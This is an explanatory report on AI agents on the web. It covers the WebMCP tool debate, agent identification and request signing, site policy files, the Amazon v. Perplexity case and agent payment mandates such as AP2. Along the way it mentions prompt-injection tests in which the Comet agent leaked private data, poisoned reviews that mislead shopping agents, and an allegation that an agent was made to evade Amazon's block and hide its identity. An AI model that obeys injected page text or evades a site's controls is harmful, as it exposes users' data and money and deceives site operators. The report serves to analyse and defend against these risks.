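WebKit also doubts that tools will be as reliable as their supporters hope. Hidde's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes WebKit's point that an agent still chooses a tool by interpreting a name and a description in ordinary language. A vague description can mislead the agent as easily as a vague label. Cáceres added in September that developers may tune their descriptions to particular models, so that a tool works well with one agent and badly with another.

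Osman (2026) develops the argument about neglect in *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility*. Like the shop's tool above, the `addToCart` example in WebMCP's own documentation sends its request straight to the server without using the page. Osman mainly worries that once agents bring in the sales, the shop will have little reason to keep the visible button's label accurate, and that a working tool will hide the fact that some customers can't use the page. He compares this with the separate "accessible versions" of websites that owners once maintained and then let decay.

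### The case for a separate tool layer

WebMCP's supporters answer that better markup would describe the controls on a page but not everything a user might want to do there. Farolino's examples to the TAG were filtering items already on the page and adding an overlay in a picture editor. A form suits neither task well, because submitting one normally loads a new page. Developers can intercept the submission with JavaScript, but then they are writing a function anyway, with a weaker description of its inputs. Andrew Nolan of Microsoft said the developers his team talks to never mention the HTML version.

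Weiss, who deploys WebMCP on Shopify storefronts, listed tools that these shops already offer, including ones for searching the catalogue, managing orders, showing a variant of a product and searching the shop's policies. He sees no practical way to define an HTML element for each of these in advance, and other kinds of site would need different ones. He compares asking for HTML alone to asking why the web needs JavaScript. He would welcome standard markup for common actions, such as adding to a basket, as a complement to these tools.

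Idan Levin of nekuda, a company that builds on WebMCP, argued that HTML could in principle describe actions with names, typed inputs, results and side effects, but would then contain a tool layer of its own. Levin added that if HTML described only the controls, the agent would still have to read the page, act, wait and read again after every step.

Farolino (2026) also points out that Siri's AI features operate Mac apps through App Intents, an interface in which each app declares its actions, even though Mac apps are known for good accessibility markup. This is the most awkward comparison for WebKit, because Apple itself chose a tool layer despite the good markup. The cases differ in that the user chose to install those apps, whereas any page she happens to open could offer tools to her agent.

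Some TAG members accept the need for tools but want the declarative version, built from HTML forms, to come first. Atkinson noted that web standards usually begin with a simple declarative feature and add a more general one later. Tools built from forms would be a safer start because users can see them and they can do only what the form does. Farolino replied that the HTML version cannot handle nested inputs or streamed results, and that important features such as service workers, which let a page's code run in the background, never had a declarative version.

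### Cost, speed and the trial figures

The evidence that tools make agents more efficient comes mainly from people who favour WebMCP. Farolino told the TAG that tools had proved "3-8x cheaper" in tokens and "4-5x faster" than operating the page. He attributed the figures to independent developers and linked to one report, but in his comment he did not name the sites, tasks or models tested.

WindTunnel, a benchmark from Levin's company, Nekuda, compares agents that use WebMCP with agents that work from the page's structure, under the same conditions. Levin reports that the agents working from the page's structure used about five to ten times as many tokens per task, cost correspondingly more, and took four to five times as long. Nekuda has published the raw results, so others can check them, but it has a commercial interest in WebMCP's success.

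By the earlier count, the agent took six actions to get from the shop's search box to the downloaded receipt, and it had to read a changed page after most of them. Three short calls to tools for searching, filling the basket and ordering could plausibly replace most of that reading. Chow and colleagues' ordinary agent also completed more tasks with named operations than with a browser alone, though that result does not confirm these figures.

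None of this settles the dispute with WebKit. A direct test would be to improve the markup of a set of sites, add tools to copies of the same sites, and compare how well agents do on each. If agents did nearly as well with the better markup, the case for tools would rest on actions that markup cannot express. Neither Farolino nor Levin describes such a test.

Farolino's other figure comes from Chrome's origin trial, in which pages had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times and HTML tools about 20,000 times. These counts don't measure how many sites use each kind of tool, because a page registers its tools again each time it loads. A single shop with ten tools and 100,000 page views a day would produce a million registrations daily and reach 172 million in less than six months. A platform such as Shopify, which can add the same tools to many storefronts, could account for much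 of the total.

The HTML figure is also uncertain. The notes of the TAG meeting the day before record Farolino mentioning "a couple million" declarative registrations, a hundred times the figure in his written comment. The notes are rough, with a gap in the same sentence, so the written figure is probably more accurate. Either figure would mean that developers in the trial mostly used JavaScript, but neither measures how often agents called the tools or whether the tools worked. Cáceres's simpler explanation for the preference was that JavaScript developers will use a JavaScript interface if given one.

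### Mozilla's position and a possible compromise

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has moved closer to the proposal. In June, according to Osman, one of Mozilla's reviewers suggested a neutral position until there was evidence of how sites use WebMCP. By August, according to Google's Farolino, Mozilla agreed that something beyond HTML was needed and supported the JavaScript version specifically, but asked for changes to it. On 9 October, Farolino wrote that Google was still working with Mozilla on those changes, and he asked the TAG to delay its conclusions until Mozilla had updated its formal position.

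After WebKit objected, Google asked the WebKit team whether the HTML version alone would be acceptable and, if not, what would make the JavaScript version acceptable. Osman proposes an answer to both questions. He likes the HTML version because the browser builds the tool from the form, so the two always match. But he accepts that markup describes controls, not whole tasks. It can identify an origin field and a date picker, but not the intention to book a trip from Berlin to Amsterdam for one adult and two infants.

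He also takes seriously what agents can do for disabled people. Léonie Watson, who chairs the W3C's board and uses a screen reader, has described an assistant that lets her search for clothes, ask about them and add them to her basket by voice. She has had almost no other way to shop for clothes independently.

Osman would therefore keep JavaScript tools but require each one to correspond to a real, accessible control on the page. The shop's `add_to_basket` tool would have to work through the visible button, so the shop would have to keep the button working too. Osman admits that a browser could check that the button exists, but not that it is any good.

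## How a website recognises an agent and states what it may do

A WebMCP tool lets a shop count the calls agents make, but the shop does not learn whose agents they are. If the shop offers no tools, it may not know that an agent has visited.

### Why an agent's visit looks like its user's

When an agent runs in the user's browser, its requests come from her home connection and carry her session cookie. The website can check other signals, but software can imitate most of them.

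A website can try to recognise an agent by its user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser gives its name and version. The browser writes this line itself, and the website cannot verify it. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to give the assistant in its Comet browser a string that would have let Amazon identify and block it. A scraper can also copy the string of an agent that sites welcome.

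An IP address shows which network a request came from. If the agent uses a remote browser, the address may belong to a data centre, which is a useful clue. But other customers may share that address, and software can route its traffic through somebody's home connection. An agent on the user's own computer usually has the same address as the rest of the household, so blocking that address would block them too.

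*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how sites used to combine these signals with others, such as request rates too high for a person. This worked well against simple scrapers. Agents that operate an ordinary browser leave fewer traces, and some avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that identified earlier bots.

Websites can sometimes detect agents that do not identify themselves. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September 2026, although Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself. But PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that it put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that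 evaded it.

Even a good detector can block many people. Suppose agents make 2% of a shop's 100,000 daily visits, and the detector catches 90% of those visits while wrongly flagging 1% of visits by people. It would block 1,800 visits by agents and 980 by people, so about a third of the blocked visits would be by people.

### Signed requests

An agent that wants sites to recognise it can sign its requests. HTTP Message Signatures, which the IETF published as RFC 9421 in 2024, let software sign chosen parts of a web request with a private key. Web Bot Auth is the IETF's project to apply these signatures to bots and agents. For an agent whose provider owns errand-agent.example, a signed request might look like this, with the long values shortened:

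```
GET /filters HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: "https://errand-agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");created=1791374400;expires=1791374460;keyid="k7Qe...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:h2Xw...:
```

The provider and the shop each have work to do:

1. The provider creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key on its servers and publishes the public key in a directory on its own website.
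2. Before each request, the provider's software assembles the text to sign. Here this consists of the shop's host name, the provider's address, the times when the signature begins and expires, an identifier for the key, and a tag that marks the purpose.
3. The software signs that text with the private key and attaches the result to the request.
4. The shop, or a security company that filters its traffic, gets the public key from the provider's directory. It assembles the same text from the request it received and checks the signature against it.
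5. If the signature is valid and has not expired, the shop applies its own policy for that provider. It might admit the agent, slow it down or refuse it.

A scraper can copy the provider's name but cannot produce the signature without the private key. It also cannot reuse a signature from one shop at another, because the signature covers the host name.

The signature in the example does not cover the path, the method or the body of the request. Anyone who obtained these headers within the minute before they expired could attach them to a different request to the same shop. RFC 9421 lets the provider sign those parts too and add a random value that the shop accepts only once.

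A valid signature shows that somebody with the provider's key signed the request, but not that the user authorised the action or that a user exists. If a poisoned review leads the agent to order the wrong filter, the order still carries a valid signature. Evidence of the user's approval has to come from something else, such as a token that carries her delegation. The signature is also no evidence of good behaviour, because an attacker can register a domain and publish a key there.

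Signing works best for remote browsers, because the provider controls the machine that sends the requests. It is harder when the agent runs in the user's own browser. If the provider installs its private key on the user's computer, anyone who extracts the key can sign as the provider. If the provider keeps the key on its own servers, the browser has to send them the details of each request for signing before it contacts the website.

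The IETF set up its Web Bot Auth working group in 2025. Engineers at Google and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, wrote the first architecture document, which was still a draft at the start of 2026. Several companies began using signatures before the standard was finished. In 2025, Cloudflare began checking them and OpenAI began signing requests from ChatGPT's remote agent. Amazon Web Services added signing, in preview, to a remote browser it offers to agent developers.

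Request signing does not identify an agent that chooses not to sign. A website cannot treat every unsigned request as suspect, because ordinary browsers do not sign their requests either. An honest agent also takes a risk by signing, since a website that recognises it can refuse it, while an agent that passes for a person may get in.

### Published rules for actions

A site that has recognised an agent still needs a way to state its rules. Many sites publish a robots.txt file, which lists the paths that crawlers (programs that collect pages in bulk) should avoid. Compliance is voluntary, and the IETF standard for the file specifies that its rules do not control access. The rules also apply to paths rather than actions, so a shop could ask crawlers to avoid its checkout but could not use the file to let agents fill a basket while requiring a person to place the order.

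A W3C community group aims to fill this gap. Wolfgang Wimmer proposed it on 22 March 2026, with four other supporters. According to W3C's *Agent-to-Web Framework (A2WF) Community Group* (2026), its mission is to develop technology that lets site operators publish machine-readable policies for agents. These could cover form filling, bookings and orders, as well as login requirements and steps that need a human check. The launch notice does not mention any means of enforcing the policies. W3C's hosting of the group does not imply endorsement, and the group had not chosen a chair at launch.

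Samuele Marro and colleagues have proposed a similar approach, a permission manifest called agent-permissions.json, in which a site lists the interactions it allows and can point agents to an API. A shop might let agents search and fill a basket but ask them not to post reviews. An agent's software could enforce such a rule by withholding the review form from the model. But the agent's provider has to build that check, and it can choose to ignore the file.

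Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, give the enforcement to the site. Their design also needs an authorisation server that the user, the agent and the site all trust:

1. The user sets the data that each of her agents may access on the site.
2. She asks the authorisation server to create a temporary key for one agent and states how far she trusts it. In the paper's example, the key lasts two hours from first use for a high-trust agent and five minutes for a low-trust one.
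3. She gives the agent the key's identifier. The server checks that the agent belongs to the right group and releases the key to it once only.
4. When the agent logs in, the site displays a random number. The agent combines the number with its key to compute a code, and submits the code with the key's identifier.
5. The site gets the same key from the server, computes the code itself and compares the two.
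6. If they match, the site opens a session for that agent. It rejects any request outside the scope that the user set.

Unlike a Web Bot Auth signature, this login gives the site evidence that the user delegated something to the agent. As with the $40 token, the limits hold only if the agent has no access to the user's ordinary session.

| Mechanism | What it expresses | What stops an agent that ignores it |
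|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Paths that crawlers should avoid | Nothing in the file |
| Agent-to-Web Framework | The site's policy on agents' actions | Nothing in the group's launch proposal |
| Permission manifest | Interactions that the site allows | Nothing in the file, though the site can block agents that it catches |
| Web Bot Auth | Which provider signed the request | The site can refuse a false signature, but an unsigned agent may pass as a person |
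| Kim and Kim's login | What the user lets a particular agent do | The site's server, unless the agent uses her own session |

### The argument for a right to delegate

These mechanisms leave open whether a site should be free to refuse an agent that the user has chosen. Pattison and colleagues argue that it usually should not. Their argument has three premises:

1. The user is entitled to use the service.
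2. A person who exercises an entitlement through an authorised delegate does not need a second entitlement for the delegate.
3. An agent that stays within her instructions, and within the limits that apply to her, is such a delegate.

They conclude that there should be a strong presumption against blocking the agent. They support the second premise with an example from medicine, where a surrogate can make decisions for a patient who is unable to, and blocking the surrogate blocks the patient's own exercise of authority. They support the third by comparing the agent to a browser. They argue that a site should not make access depend on which browser a visitor prefers, so it should be equally neutral about the visitor's agent.

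The medical comparison is strong for someone like Léonie Watson, for whom an assistant offered a rare way to shop for clothes independently. It is weaker for most shoppers, who could place the order themselves, so a refusal makes shopping less convenient for them but doesn't prevent it.

The first premise is the easiest to dispute. A shop can reply that it opened the customer's account on condition that she would not use an agent, so she was never entitled to use one. To answer this, Pattison and colleagues need to show that the shop may not impose such a condition.

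They do consider the related objection that if sites can forbid a customer from sharing her account with another person, sites should also be able to forbid her from sharing it with an agent. They answer that the other person might otherwise have paid for access, whereas an agent doesn't benefit from access and was never a potential customer. That is true of the software, but its provider may earn subscription fees or collect data from the visit.

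The presumption also depends on agents identifying themselves and, in general, the person who authorised them, and on sites disclosing how they treat agents. A site could still restrict agents in response to a concrete risk if the restriction addresses that risk, no milder measure would work, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Valid reasons could include preventing fraud, limiting server load, protecting other people's privacy and keeping a support group for humans, but not protecting the site's competitive position.

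### The site's reasons to refuse

Security is the strongest reason for sites to restrict agents. In Wang and colleagues' tests, injected instructions made Comet leak private data in most runs. A shop may then have to deal with disputed orders and stolen accounts. However, such results do not justify banning all agents from every action. The shop could let agents compare filters but require a passkey to place the order.

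Agents can also increase a site's costs. Pattison and colleagues have heard from platforms that an agent may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person for the same request. If 5% of a shop's visitors used such agents, traffic would nearly double, from 100 units to 95 + 5 × 20 = 195. The multiplier is hearsay, not a measurement, and crawlers that collect training data still account for most of the extra load sites report. Limiting request rates would also be milder than banning agents.

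The advertising argument depends more on how the site earns its money. The Indian Express reports in *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* that Perplexity accused Amazon of wanting to block its agent because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising". Pattison and colleagues think lost advertising revenue is probably not a good enough reason to block agents, since the law lets people use ad blockers. But a right to use an ad blocker does not oblige a site to serve the people who use one, and a small publisher that relies on advertising may have no other income. Pattison and colleagues suggest that agents could make small payments for content instead, but admit they have no complete plan for funding the web.

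Many sites prohibit automated access in their terms of service. Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. In this comparison, the agent is a business that stands between the shop and its customer, whereas in the browser comparison it is the customer's own tool. Comet has features of both, because it runs on the user's computer but depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers.

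### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter dated 31 October, accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently" in the store. A few days later, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law.

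In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon customers' password-protected accounts. She found strong evidence that it entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. On that view, the agent needed Amazon's consent as well as the customer's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon put the order on hold while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

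The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and three other organisations filed a brief supporting Perplexity, while the publishers' group News/Media Alliance (2026) supported Amazon. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes another brief, in which civil liberties groups warned that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalism and research that rely on automated tools.

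The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on 4 August. The judges held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. In a passage quoted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), they described how Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. The court also thought the order "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

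The ruling concerned only a temporary order and two computer-crime laws, and the court limited it to the facts of the case, according to Retail Insight Network. It did not give users a right to use agents on Amazon, nor did it require Amazon to stop using technical barriers. The same reasoning might not protect a provider that runs a remote browser, because the provider's own machine then connects to the shop.

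Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. Because the August ruling depended on how Comet works, new evidence about those servers could matter a great deal.

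Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before. Users saw a popup warning that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon also objected that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods, because it uses them from secure storage. Both claims could be true, since a provider can store a password without showing it to the model.

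The popup points to a difficulty with the contract argument. The customer agreed to Amazon's conditions, so she is the most obvious person to have broken them. Amazon can close her account but is unlikely to want to sue her. To hold the agent's provider responsible, Amazon needs a contract with the provider or another legal basis.

At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended case but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The judge has not yet decided whether Perplexity did anything unlawful.

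Under the standards that Pattison and colleagues propose, Perplexity should have let Amazon identify its agent. Once Amazon could identify the agent, it would have needed a better reason to refuse it than protecting its advertising or its own AI tools. The two duties depend on each other. If agents must identify themselves but sites can refuse them for any reason, providers have a strong incentive to hide their agents.

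### Prices, tracking and approved agents

A site that recognises agents can also treat them differently without refusing them. A shop could show a filter at $38 to people and $43 to agents, or leave its cheapest filters out of the pages it sends to agents. The user might never find out, because she sees only what her agent reports. She could check an important price in her own browser, but that would use up some of the time the agent saved. Pattison and colleagues argue that a site that secretly degrades agents' access may already be breaking US consumer law if it leads customers to believe they have full access.

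Signatures could also become a new way to track people. If all of a provider's users share one key, the signature reveals only which agent they use. If each user's agent has its own key, every site it visits can recognise that key, and sites could combine their records to follow the user even after she deletes her cookies. Pattison and colleagues suggest that where a person could visit anonymously, her agent should be able to show that someone has authorised it without revealing who.

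An agent's provider may be better able to track a user than any site is. Two Californians filed a proposed class action against Perplexity on 27 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*. They allege that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of each page they visited, even after they had switched off its access to their browsing history and while they were not using the assistant. A full address can contain search terms. No court has ruled on the allegations, and Perplexity had not filed a response by 30 November.

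Sites may also decide to admit only agents from companies they know. Anyone with a domain can publish a key, so signing alone does not exclude small developers. But a shop has little reason to trust an unfamiliar key, and may leave the decision to the company that filters its traffic. An agent a student writes for herself could then be blocked by thousands of sites, even if it behaves well, while agents from large providers are admitted.

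Shops with their own assistants also have a competitive reason to keep the list short. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon was trying to stifle competition to promote its own AI tools. Amazon's stated reasons are openness and customers' security, but a shop can have both these motives and a competitive one. A rule that made shops publish their criteria and apply them to their own assistants would make it easier to tell these motives apart.

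## Purchases by agents: signed mandates and spending limits

A shop that recognises an agent still doesn't know whether the user agreed to what the agent is buying. A card payment passes through companies that run neither the agent nor the browser, so they can check it independently. If one of them receives signed proof that the user set a $40 limit, it can refuse a $45 payment even when a web page has misled the agent.

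Payment protocols call such a record a mandate. Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. In March 2026, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Fourez (2026) presents it in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* as a way to know that an agent is doing what the user asked "and nothing more". Both are at an early stage, with AP2 at version 0.2 and Verifiable Intent at 0.1.

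AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model involved in a purchase as a potential attacker.

### Buying with the user present

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits the user's approval into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card. It goes to the shop's payment processor and to the credential provider (a digital wallet, for example), which holds the user's payment details. The card network may receive it too.

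The user approves both mandates on a trusted surface, which is a screen that no language model controls. It can belong to a wallet, a bank's app, the browser or the agent's own app. If she is there when the agent reaches the checkout, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills the basket. The shop signs a checkout that lists the filter and the $38 total.
2. The agent's software drafts the two mandates. Each contains a hash of the signed checkout, a short code that would change if anyone altered it.
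3. The trusted surface shows the user what she is approving. She confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which compares the hash with its own checkout.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The processor and the shop each return a signed receipt.

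All these checks have to run in ordinary code, even at a company that otherwise uses a language model to handle orders.

If the user has a credential from an issuer that the shop and the payment companies trust, the trusted surface signs in step 3 with the key tied to that credential. Alternatively, the agent's provider collects the user's approval and signs with its own key. This is simpler to set up, but the signature then shows only that the provider vouches for her approval, and everyone who checks it has to decide which providers to trust.

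AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary checkout can often replace this procedure when the user is present. Mandates become more useful when she is not.

### A mandate signed beforehand

Suppose the filter is out of stock and the user does not want to wait. She can sign open mandates, which set limits on a purchase the agent will make later. A shortened open payment mandate might look like this, with plain host names in place of full addresses:

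```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 4000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [ { "id": "shop-1", "name": "Shop", "website": "shop.example" } ] },
    { "type": "payment.reference", "conditional_transaction_id": "FzLo..." }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(the agent's public key)" },
  "exp": 1791460800
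}
```

The amount is in cents, so 4000 means $40. The reference links the payment to the matching open checkout mandate, which can list acceptable shops and products. The public key binds the mandate to the agent, as with a key-bound access token. This mandate expires at noon UTC on 8 October 2026.

When the filter is back in stock, the agent's software writes closed mandates for the exact purchase and signs them with the agent's key. The shop and the payment companies receive the open and closed versions together and check the purchase against each limit. If their software does not recognise a limit, it must treat that limit as violated.

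Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes three layers of signatures, each containing the key that must sign the next one.

| Layer | Who signs it | What it records | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The link between the user's card and the key on her device | About a year |
| 2 | The user's device | The final purchase, or limits on a later one | About 15 minutes for a final purchase, 24 hours to 30 days for limits |
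| 3, only if she is absent | The agent | The purchase it chose, with one part for the card network and another for the shop | About five minutes |

### Which purchases the checks refuse

An agent could make four purchases the user would not want: a $45 filter, a $38 filter from a different shop, a second $38 filter, and a poor $39 filter that the agent chose because of persuasive text on a web page.

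The comparison below includes a simpler alternative, a payment token with built-in limits. OpenAI and Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol on 29 September 2025. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, the protocol connects an AI assistant directly to a shop's checkout and uses a shared token from Stripe for payment. The comparison uses a hypothetical token of this kind, which the issuer has limited to one payment of up to $40 at the user's usual shop.

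| Attempted purchase | AP2, user present | AP2, mandate signed beforehand | Payment token with the assumed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 filter | Goes through if she approves it | The credential provider refuses it | The issuer refuses it |
| Different shop | Goes through if she approves it | The credential provider refuses it | The issuer refuses it |
| Second filter | Needs a new approval | The agent's software should stop it, and payment companies may | The issuer refuses it |
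| Poor $39 filter | Goes through if she approves it | Goes through, unless the mandate lists products and omits this one | Goes through |

When the user is present, AP2 has no preset spending limit to enforce. Its checks ensure that the purchase matches what she approved, so the shop cannot show her $38 and then charge $45. They do not protect her if she approves a $45 purchase without reading the screen.

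When a mandate has been signed beforehand, the credential provider checks whether the final amount is within the range in AP2's *Payment Mandate*. The range applies to the whole payment, including any delivery charge.

The second purchase is harder to stop because, as with an access token, a limit on each payment does not cap the total. AP2 forbids the agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. The agent software that enforces this rule is supposed to be separate from the language model. AP2 allows payment companies to reject a duplicate but does not require them to. The mandate could include a total budget of $40 and a rule on repeat use, but the payment side would then have to keep a running total. Without a running total, the same problem could arise under Verifiable Intent, because the agent could sign a new third layer while the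 user's limits remained valid.

Whether AP2 prevents the purchase of the poor filter depends on the product list. An open checkout mandate can list acceptable products by identifier. If the user chose one suitable filter and the mandate lists only that one, an honest shop will refuse to substitute another. But the user may not yet know which products to list. The agent's software also drafts the list, so a misleading review read beforehand could lead it to include the poor filter. The user would then have to recognise the poor filter by its title on the trusted surface.

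The shop itself checks the product list. The payment companies receive a hash of the checkout but normally not its contents, so a dishonest shop could ignore the list and still pass their checks on the amount and payee. Someone would have to examine the checkout mandate to discover the mismatch.

Verifiable Intent also lets the user restrict line items, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are informational, and software does not enforce them as limits. Neither protocol includes a test for whether a filter works well.

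The token in this example stops the same purchases as AP2, and it leaves less doubt about the second purchase because its issuer keeps the count. A mandate mainly adds evidence that other companies can check. A $40 limit in a token shows that the issuer set the limit, but not what the user saw or agreed to.

A card network's programme can work alongside mandates. According to Legal Context Protocol, Mastercard Agent Pay registers agents and gives them special payment tokens, which shops can accept through standard card fields without writing new code. However, recognising the agent does not show whether the user wanted a particular purchase, such as a $45 filter. PPC Land reported in March that Mastercard planned to release tools for using Verifiable Intent with Agent Pay.

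### Evidence and liability in a dispute

After a purchase, AP2 leaves four signed records: the two mandates and a receipt for each. The agent may hold all four. The shop can keep the checkout records, while the credential provider, the processor and the network can keep the payment records. To settle a dispute, someone recomputes the hash of the checkout and confirms that all four records refer to the same purchase.

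This would resolve some disputes easily. If the shop charged $45 for a checkout that the user had approved at $38, the mismatch would be clear. If the agent bought an unlisted filter, the checkout mandate would show that the shop should have refused the order.

With the poor-quality $39 filter, however, the records would support the shop. They would show that the purchase met the user's limits, but not the misleading page the agent had read. Her best remedy might be an ordinary return. AP2's sample checkout includes a 30-day returns policy covered by the shop's signature, so the shop could not later deny having offered it.

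AP2 does not specify who bears the loss. Its designers intend the records to help payment networks set their own liability rules. The designers leave open how long companies must keep the records and how a network should obtain the checkout mandate from the shop or the agent. Mastercard places dispute resolution outside the scope of Verifiable Intent.

The user could blame the agent's maker for a model that relies on misleading reviews, while the maker could answer that she had authorised any filter under $40. Both could blame the shop for publishing the review. Vaughn (2026), in *What Agent Commerce Needs From Product Data*, reports that Claudia Caluori of Studio Polimeni holds the business that deploys an automated actor liable for it. That principle is harder to apply to a shopping agent that one company makes and a customer instructs than to a shop's own sales bot.

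### Weak points in the mandates

A mandate limits the agent only as precisely as its terms allow. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The amount and quantity are easy to check, but none of AP2's built-in limits can express "near the main stage". Developers can add new kinds of limit, but a shop that has not implemented one must treat it as not met. This is safe, but the user may then have to approve the purchase.

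An individual IETF draft points out that Verifiable Intent's limits cover what the agent may buy and how it may pay, but not conditions outside the purchase. A user who wants a new filter only when her old one has worn out therefore has no standard way to say so. When a mandate is vague, merchants can ask for confirmation. AP2 allows this when a request does not name a specific product, and The Paypers reports that Verifiable Intent gives merchants enough information to judge whether they should ask.

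AP2's examples are also inconsistent about units. The rule for an amount range calls for whole cents, but one example has a maximum of 100.50, while another follows the rule and writes a $200 limit as 20000. A program that read the 4000 in the water-filter mandate as dollars would let the agent spend $4,000 instead of $40.

The keys used to sign approvals are an attractive target for theft. If the agent's provider signs for its users, an attacker who obtained its key could forge approvals for many of them at once, while a stolen device key would normally expose one user. AP2 requires providers to keep their signing key away from the agent and to prevent its use without the trusted surface. An attacker who stole both the agent's private key and an open mandate could buy within the mandate's limits until it expired, which is a reason to prefer mandates that last an hour to ones that last 30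 days.

Even a genuine signature is little evidence that the agent has good judgement. Pico (2026), in *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills*, points out that Verifiable Intent proves that the cardholder authorised the agent but not that the agent can be trusted. The article promotes a product meant to fill this gap, but the distinction is sound and also applies to AP2.

A mandate, like a spending limit in an access token, does not restrict an agent that can pay through the user's logged-in session. AP2 includes an error message for shops that do not support mandates, and software may respond to it by falling back to an ordinary checkout. The agent could then exceed the $40 limit unless something else stopped it from completing the order.

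### Who sees the purchase records

Both protocols use selective disclosure, which lets the agent reveal parts of a signed document without revealing the rest. If the user approved three shops, the agent can prove to one of them that it is on the list without naming the other two. The trusted surface can add decoy entries to hide how many alternatives there were. Mastercard says that each party receives only the information it needs, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*.

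The card network therefore need not learn that the user bought a water filter. This would matter more for glucose test strips, which reveal a medical condition. However, the payment mandate still contains the payee and the amount, so a payment to a specialist medical shop may reveal the condition. The mandate can also contain fraud signals that the trusted surface collected.

Selective disclosure gives the user much less protection from the agent's provider. The agent may store both mandates and their receipts, and its provider may also have the conversation that led to the purchase. Shops and payment companies can also agree to pool their records, and the shared hash makes the two sets easy to match. AP2 needs that link for disputes, so its designers cannot simply remove it.

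### FIDO's working groups and the Zurich workshop

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The alliance's Agentic Authentication and Payments Technical Working Groups will continue turning AP2 into a standard. They still have to settle basic parts of it. For example, AP2 chains the user's signature to the agent's using a method from an individual draft.

The W3C and GS1, which manages product barcode numbers, held a workshop on e-commerce for humans and AI agents in Zurich on 8 and 9 September 2026, with Google as host. In May, ianbjacobs (2026) had written in a discussion of the W3C's Payment Request interface that the community's direction should be much clearer after the workshop. The W3C, FIDO and the card-standards body EMVCo had also not yet settled how they would work together.

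Vaughn writes that the workshop ended without a formal outcomes report, but the article appeared within a day of the event, so a report may have followed. The outlet calls Vaughn a "Forkast mind", which suggests that software may have written the article, so its details need confirmation from participants.

According to Vaughn, the workshop centred on whether an agent can identify the exact product a user wants. This is also a problem for mandates, because AP2's product identifier will often be a shop's own stock number, which may mean nothing at another shop. Google's and OpenAI's commerce protocols instead rely on the Global Trade Item Number (GTIN), the number behind a product's barcode, which stays the same from shop to shop.

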